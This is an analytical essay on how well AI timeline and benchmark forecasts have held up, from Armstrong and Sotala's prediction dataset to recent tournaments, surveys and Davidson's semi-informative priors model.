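Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given with a 50% chance, or the median respondent's date in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used it without adjustment. These rules can create differences that the forecasters did not intend. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's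 method could put them fifty years apart.

The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also found a cluster 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which contained 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). A common explanation is that forecasters choose about twenty years because it makes their work seem important and nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. The cluster may instead come from the popularity of round numbers, since the range includes both 20 and 25. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of a preference for that range.

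Armstrong and Sotala drew a stronger conclusion from the similarity of the two groups, that experts could not be distinguished from non-experts. This finding resulted from a mistake. Katja Grace, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column recording whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. An AI researcher who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Good and four other people appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in a 2016 post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

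Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table shows what share of each group's predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and what share fell more than 75 years ahead. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10–25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
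| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different from one another, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The original evidence against the experts therefore no longer holds, but the differences don't show that any group is more accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar pattern of waiting times. That result holds despite the spreadsheet error, but the failed group could only include predictions with dates before 2012, which excluded most of the long waits. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. In this version, the six predictions from before 1980 all had waits below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the earliest forecasters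 were probably more optimistic than later ones.

### Which tasks suit experts

Sotala argued that the wider case against expert dates still stood, because experts disagree so much, many have been wrong, and the task is one at which people rarely become skilled. For the last point, he and Armstrong had used earlier research on when expert judgement works. They listed ten contrasts:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
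|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problems are fairly predictable | The problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get none |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
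| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot split it |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala thought that predicting human-level AI clearly met only one of the favourable conditions, that people expect errors. They considered feedback especially important, and someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets none for most of their career. Forecasters can improve these conditions by splitting the problem into parts, building a model or making shorter-term predictions along the way, but surprisingly few had done so.

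Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, meaning a large amount of known work, from insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Some forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in the year computers matched the brain's processing power. That treats building AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often failed to show that no new insights were needed.

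AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that the predicted dates differ so widely that most of them must be wrong, but that they could still be informative when combined.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, who collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

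Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be. If everyone predicted AI for the year they expected to die, a 30-year-old might say fifty years and a 60-year-old twenty, so the correlation would be close to −1, but it was −0.017.

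A weaker version of the claim, that many people expect human-level AI within their lifetimes, is true. But someone who predicts it in twenty years will usually expect to be alive then, however they feel about death. Wishful thinking might still affect predictions about copying minds, which would offer a more direct escape from death than human-level AI would.

### Optimists choose the field

AI Impacts found that, among predictions of human-level AI made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years and the least optimistic by at least sixty, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. These figures come from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others.

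The gap could arise even if nobody reasoned badly. Imagine 300 well-informed students deciding whether to work on general AI, which will in fact take forty years. A hundred of them estimate twenty years, a hundred estimate forty and a hundred estimate sixty, so their average is exactly right. People who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it, so suppose that 30 of the first hundred join the field, 10 of the second and 5 of the third. The average estimate within the field is then:

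(30 × 20 + 10 × 40 + 5 × 60) ÷ 45 ≈ 29 years

Each person has made an honest estimate and a sensible career choice, but the field's forecast is eleven years too early. Surveying more of its members would not correct the error, because the same self-selection applies to all of them.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection bias probably makes AI researchers' dates too early, and AGI researchers' dates more so, perhaps by decades. The gap between the two groups can't prove this, since AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about the subject. In one survey, computer scientists' views also differed little from other academics', although selection into AI should have some effect there too. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' own 2024 survey was 2042, midway between the two old medians. The wider field has therefore moved towards the optimists,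 though this doesn't settle who was right.

Public predictions are also subject to selection, because people with an exciting date have more reason to publish it. AI Impacts found that public statements predicted human-level AI roughly a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people did. Survey dates were eleven years later than public ones for AI researchers, but two years earlier for AGI researchers in the same set of interviews.

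### What base rate the predictions supply

By 2012, all 15 predictions of human-level AI that had come due were wrong. These failures are not 15 separate pieces of evidence for a 100% base rate of failure, because all the forecasters were predicting the same event, which had not happened. An observer in 2012 would have counted the same 15 failures whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2013 or 2213.

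The only errors we can see so far are also predictions that were too early. A prediction that AI will come in 2150, or never, cannot be shown to be too pessimistic until AI arrives. Most of the 95 predictions were still open in 2012, and half of them gave 2030 or later. An analyst who averages only the known errors will always conclude that forecasters predict AI too early.

When a prominent researcher says "twenty years", the history of failed predictions is a good reason to assume that predictability is low. But no human-level AI had arrived by 2012, so these predictions provide no average wait to regress the forecast towards. The years without success are some evidence about the date, and statistical models can turn them into a probability, but that calculation uses the length of the wait and doesn't need the failed forecasts.

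Narrower milestones are more useful for judging predictions because some of them have been reached. Simon expected a computer to become chess champion in ten years, and it took forty. This doesn't justify multiplying the timelines in today's forecasts by four, because people remember Simon's prediction for how badly it failed. A fair average would also have to include the forgotten predictions that came true.

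The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection ends just as researchers were turning to the large neural networks behind today's systems. People who now expect AI soon can fairly argue that the methods have changed, but Simon's methods were also new when he made his predictions in 1957.

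Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and not about human-level AI. People often count that decade as a second wave of failed optimism about human-level AI. If he is right, the field has had only one clear wave, from about 1956 to 1973, which is very little evidence for estimating how the next one will turn out.

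## Forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasts about narrow questions can be checked much sooner than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Since 2021, several organisations have collected forecasts of how AI will score on specific tests. Most of the forecasts that have come due were too low.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind for predicting the best AI score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June in each of the next four years. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1%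 and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

On the other two benchmarks, progress was only somewhat faster than forecast for recognising what happens in videos, and somewhat slower for classifying images altered to fool the system.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which accounts for some of the narrowness of their forecasts. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, a score AI reached in 2022.

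A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a base rate that might have helped: how fast scores usually rise after a new benchmark is published. On one language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example recalled after a surprise doesn't establish a base rate, but taking the outside view here might have made the forecasts more optimistic.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th, so he did well on both. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he explains that he looked at overall trends, listed possible improvements, such as larger models, and guessed how much each would add. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He made both forecasts partly by studying the details of the case, which is the inside view,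 but two good forecasts are not much of a track record.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecast came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger effort that ran from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the participants debated again and revised their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

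By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI actually achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
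| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How surprising is it that all four happened? If the outcomes were independent, a superforecaster with these probabilities would have given the combination a chance of:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the specialists'. But better language models raise scores on all of these tests, so a forecaster who underestimates language models will be wrong about all of them. In the extreme case, where the easier outcomes always accompany the Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' chance for the combination is 2.3%. Their true figure is somewhere between one in 32,000 and 2.3%, and the four misses are probably closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

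Some of the superforecasters' trouble with MATH came from not knowing the latest result. In July 2022, the language model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt points out that the superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024. They raised this a lot in the final stage, but their final forecasts were still too low. One participant argued for a correction based on track record, warning against underestimating progress again because everyone had vastly underestimated MATH scores in the first year of Steinhardt's contest.

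The participants were too optimistic about climate technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters greatly underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the specialists' forecast was a dollar per kilogram lower still. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

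Superforecasters expected less change than specialists did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate than the specialists about AI but more accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields. Which group scores better on a set of questions may depend mostly on how many of them are about fast-moving technologies.

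Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules. One rule predicted that nothing would change, and the other continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

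This result is not as bad as it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules are hard to beat on such questions. A no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. For example, it would have predicted 6.9% on MATH in June 2022, when the actual score was 50.3%.

The tournament's organisers also checked whether accurate short-range forecasters had distinctive views about risks up to 2100, hoping to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found no consistent relationship between short-range accuracy and those views, so someone who predicted test scores well might be no better than others at predicting when AI will do all human work.

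### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Another group of forecasters did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, gives the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores in brackets in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey.

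| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, a score of 1 means performance equal to that of human experts on machine learning problems. The forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

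Most of these forecasters had come from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Within this group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. This gives little reason to think that people who expect AI soon are better at forecasting it. A person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers.

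The LEAP panel has underestimated progress on several of the same kinds of questions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. He reports that the score was 40% at the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch's figure, and 94% by September 2026.

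LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert in LEAP's fourth wave predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problems keep changing.

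The 33% is a rough estimate because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% interval for its success rate on problems like these would run from about 15% to 58%. A reader of the institute's post also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, but had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2's result was therefore a large improvement on any one of those models, but a smaller one on their combined total.

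The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also look too slow, but they are not clearly wrong yet. In LEAP's eighth wave, the experts and superforecasters expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd counts the forecast as already met, but that figure had passed only the public's median, with more than seven months left in the year.

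### Famous unsolved problems

The largest miss was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have done it within two years of the survey.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. At the time, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. In late October, Todd still described it as not formally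 validated. Anyone can run the Lean check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, but no report of a completed outside verification seems to have appeared by early December.

By then, a different proof had firmer support. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day, checking both that it is correct and that it proves the right statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

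On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that the proof depended on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. Doubts about this proof don't apply to OpenAI's, and the two have to be checked separately.

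Claude clearly seems to have given the kind of substantial help with the Riemann hypothesis that LEAP asked about in 2025, when the median expert put the chance of it by the end of 2027 at 10%. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he does not yet understand all of the argument. But he chose the approach, so a strict reader could still say that AI has not solved the hypothesis.

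Even so, those experts' low forecast for 2027 may score well. If the Clay Institute's two-year rule applies to the question, as many of them thought, a proof from November 2026 cannot count before November 2028. Most of them were presumably still as surprised by the proof as everyone else. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute's president had told the BBC that the rules date from before AI.

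The 2054 date also needs some care. It looks wrong by 28 years, but it is only a median. Suppose a researcher thinks a solution is equally likely in any year until it comes, with a 50% chance within 29 years. The chance of one within the first two years is then:

1 − 0.5^(2/29) ≈ 5%

An event given a 5% chance happened. That is a bad miss, but it is similar in size to the superforecasters' misses on MATH and MMLU.

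### AI 2027 and the company leaders

Some people predicted faster progress than has happened. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast. By July 2026 they had more data, and a preliminary analysis put the figure at about 75%.

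The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories. When they averaged over individual predictions instead, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84 even in the original grading, though they considered this a worse measure. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%.

Progress relative to the scenario also varied widely among the quantities behind the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Valuations were well behind. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October. The length of coding tasks that AI could do was almost exactly on pace compared with the writers' own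 model, but at 0.66 of the pace on their originally published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so a pace of 0.65 doesn't mean their median forecasts were off by that much. If there are more ways for things to go slowly than quickly, the most likely date will come before the median, and most outcomes will be slower than the scenario.

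The writers also graded their own predictions, and some quantities, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, are hard to measure. They judged that speedup to be behind pace mainly because they now think it was lower in early 2025 than they had assumed. But they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can check their work.

Todd suggests that company leaders were also too optimistic, but only a little, and that what they said would happen in six months generally happened in six to eighteen. This is his impression, not a systematic score, and it would be easy to remember the boldest claims and forget the rest. Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems, which many LEAP experts cited, can be checked. His year and a half ended in mid-2026 without a solution. OpenAI announced its proof about two months later, so if that proof holds, Hassabis was nearly right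 about AI in general, though wrong about his own company.

### Revenue, use and jobs

Forecasters who are accurate about what AI can do may still be wrong about its effects. The AI Digest's forecasters, who predicted benchmark scores well, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of that error came from the survey itself. It gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow by a factor of 16 ÷ 4.7, or about 3.4. If they had applied that growth to the right starting figure, they would have predicted:

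3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $22 billion

The old figure therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow 3.4 times when it grew almost five times.

Superforecasters on the LEAP panel made a similar mistake a little later. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also somewhat underestimated AI use at work. They predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

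Public concern grew much less than forecast. The AI Digest's forecasters thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people. Todd says most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks there have been none. If so, they were right, but assuming no change would have given the same forecast.

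The survey's one set of questions about danger covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Forecasters put the chance of a rating rising during 2025 at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch thinks the forecasters underestimated how much a model could help someone without expertise make such weapons. But the rating is also OpenAI's own decision, and some forecasters had guessed that the company would be reluctant to raise it.

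The forecasters had to estimate more than ability on these questions, because revenue also depends on how quickly firms buy a product and how much they pay for it. Epoch suspects its forecasters did worse here partly because they had poorer data on past trends. That would also explain why some forecasts were too high and others too low.

### The bias from scoring only arrivals

Most of these scores show that forecasters expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, but the choice of which forecasts to score can exaggerate this. Suppose a forecaster gives dates for ten milestones. She forecasts three years for each of the five that look close and ten years for each of the five that look distant. On average she is exactly right about both groups, as the invented numbers in the table show. After four years, an analyst scores her using only the milestones that have been reached.

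| Forecast wait | Actual waits | Arrived within four years | Average wait of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 2 | 2 years |

The analyst finds that her near dates were half a year too late and her distant date was eight years too late. This result is wrong entirely because she left out the milestones that had not arrived. Her distant milestones took more than three times as long as her near ones on average, but the only one she counted took less time than the near ones, which makes it look as if she had no idea which milestones would come first.

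Distant dates that turn out much too late are one sign of impression matching, but scoring only the milestones that have arrived produces that sign by itself. We can score the survey date of 2054 in 2026, for example, only because the milestone came very early. Other milestones that researchers expected in the 2050s may arrive then or never, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

The tournament's MATH and MMLU questions avoid this bias because they were about the best score in 2024. The Olympiad question is still subject to it, because it was about the year of the first gold medal and had an answer by mid-2025 only because the medal came early. Without that question, the average probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for the superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for the specialists, so the forecasts still look too slow, but by somewhat less.

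Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results, even when the deadline is fixed. Todd published his comparison in October 2026, and several of its forecasts were for the end of that year. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast can be shown to be too low by October, but not too high until 31 December. Any comparison made before the deadline will therefore find too many underestimates. Todd says one of his own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies, may end up too high, and it was still open when he wrote. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are so large that they will stand whatever happens by December, but they are not a fair sample of what the panel predicted.

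### Whether the misses look like impression matching

Even if forecasters have, on average, predicted that AI's abilities would arrive too late, they may have been following base rates. At a rate of one Millennium problem solved every 25 years, there is an even chance of another solution within about 17 years. Someone applying that rate in December 2024 would have predicted a solution by anyone in 2042, and a solution by AI later. The researchers' date of 2054 is not far from what that rate implies.

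If forecasters rely on impression matching, milestones that look easy should come later than forecast and ones that look hard should come sooner. A few cases fit this pattern. Some of the AI Digest's forecasters argued that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified especially suited the newest models, and the median forecast was too high. Some expected Cybench to be hard and didn't extrapolate its trend, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But FrontierMath looked harder than any of these, and its median forecast was almost perfect.

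Individual cases like this prove little, because there are always examples on either side. A better test would compare forecasts with outcomes over many milestones and check whether the milestones with the most extreme forecasts had less extreme results. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for AI. A very small version is possible with the AI Digest's four percentage scores, comparing the forecast rise in each score with the actual rise.

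| Benchmark | Forecast rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| Cybench | 27 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 16 | 16.7 |

The forecasters got the order almost right, and the actual rises were more spread out than the forecast ones. This is the opposite of what impression matching predicts. But the result depends on the starting scores, and the table uses the ones that include o3. With the scores from before o3, FrontierMath had the largest forecast rise but only the third-largest actual one, and the forecast rises have no useful relation to the actual ones. We also don't know which starting scores each person had in mind, because the organisers updated the survey's figures several weeks after it opened.

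To find out whether individuals are too extreme, an analyst also needs each person's forecasts on many questions, because a median can hide extreme forecasts. If one person forecasts 20% and another 80%, both may be matching their forecasts to a strong impression, but their median is 50%.

The tournament has such data, and its comparison with trend extrapolation offers a hint. Call the difference between a person's forecast and the trend f, and the difference between the outcome and the trend a. The forecaster's error is a − f, and the error of the trend rule is simply a. If we score by squared error, the forecaster fails to beat the trend when:

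average of (a − f)² ≥ average of a²

Multiplying out the left side and rearranging gives:

average of (a × f) ÷ average of f² ≤ ½

The left side of this second line is the share of each departure from the trend that the forecaster should have kept to minimize error. So a forecaster who did no better than the trend should have kept at most half. For example, if the trend pointed to 40% and the forecaster said 60%, a forecast of 50% or less would have been better on average.

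We would expect this from people who don't regress their forecasts enough, with the trend in place of the reference-class average. It is only a hint, because the institute may not have scored forecasts by squared error and because the result covers all 38 questions. Many of those were about things that barely changed, where almost any departure from the trend was a mistake. On the AI questions, the forecasters may have needed to depart further from the trend, at least upwards. We can't tell from the tournament whether they needed to, because it had only a handful of AI questions and most of their outcomes moved together.

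## Models that compute dates from base rates and trends

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Several researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive with similar formulas, based on the record of past technologies, the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete. Each of these models needs at least one number that nobody has measured, and that number has a large effect on the date. The models may therefore not avoid impression matching, even though a formula does not respond to impressive demonstrations.

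### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows nothing about the universe except that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n sunrises in n days, the chance of another is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After three days this is 80%, not 100%, because three days are too few to be certain that the sun always rises. Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, gives the same answer.

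Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He started the count in 1956, when the field held its founding meeting at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the chance of failing again in the next year was 65/66. To get the chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036, we multiply the yearly chances, and nearly everything cancels:

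65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. However, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon was. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade to 99%.

### Davidson's extension

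Davidson kept the method but replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. In terms of imaginary observations, research now begins after one success and N − 1 failures. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The formula gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years, so someone who chooses N = 300 would have said in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries.

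With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives the same figures as Davidson's report. The table also shows the figures for the end of 2026, when n = 70 and m = 10, and what they would be if the field were twice as old.

| N | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | The same, after 140 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
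| 300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Raising N from 2 to 300 cuts the chance by almost a factor of five. If N is 300, doubling the years of failure hardly changes it, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years without it. Their estimate for a single year falls only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely soon. In this model, a very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was extremely difficult at the start.

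The chance of AGI by 2036 also fell between 2020 and 2026 for every N. In those six years AI went from failing at school contest mathematics to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the model counts them only as six more years without AGI. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is. He was asking what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He meant the answer as a starting point that other evidence could change. In 2021 he thought such evidence would lower the near-term figures, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

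### Where N comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to estimate N. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the ten years from 2027, using his figures.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggested | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
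| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

For the first class, which Davidson thought the most relevant, he listed eleven achievements that took a median of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, so the list is little help in estimating how often such projects fail, which is partly why his figure is cautious. The second class is a check on the method. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one of them to arrive every twenty years. If the formula gave each technology a high chance, it would predict far more arrivals than that. For the third class, he assumed that only two developments in history have been transformative enough to count.

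The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but Davidson considered them the least informative about AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak. He combined them by judgement, without a formula, and settled on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

### Counting research effort and computing power

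The formula counts each calendar year as one trial, although there were few AI researchers in 1960 and a great many in 2020. To account for differences in effort, Davidson also ran the model with each trial defined as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done to date.

He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years, and the sixteen to 2036 as about 40. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes:

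40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

This is also Davidson's figure, about twice the result for calendar years. Counting effort adds to both past failures and future attempts, but the extra failures matter less when N is large.

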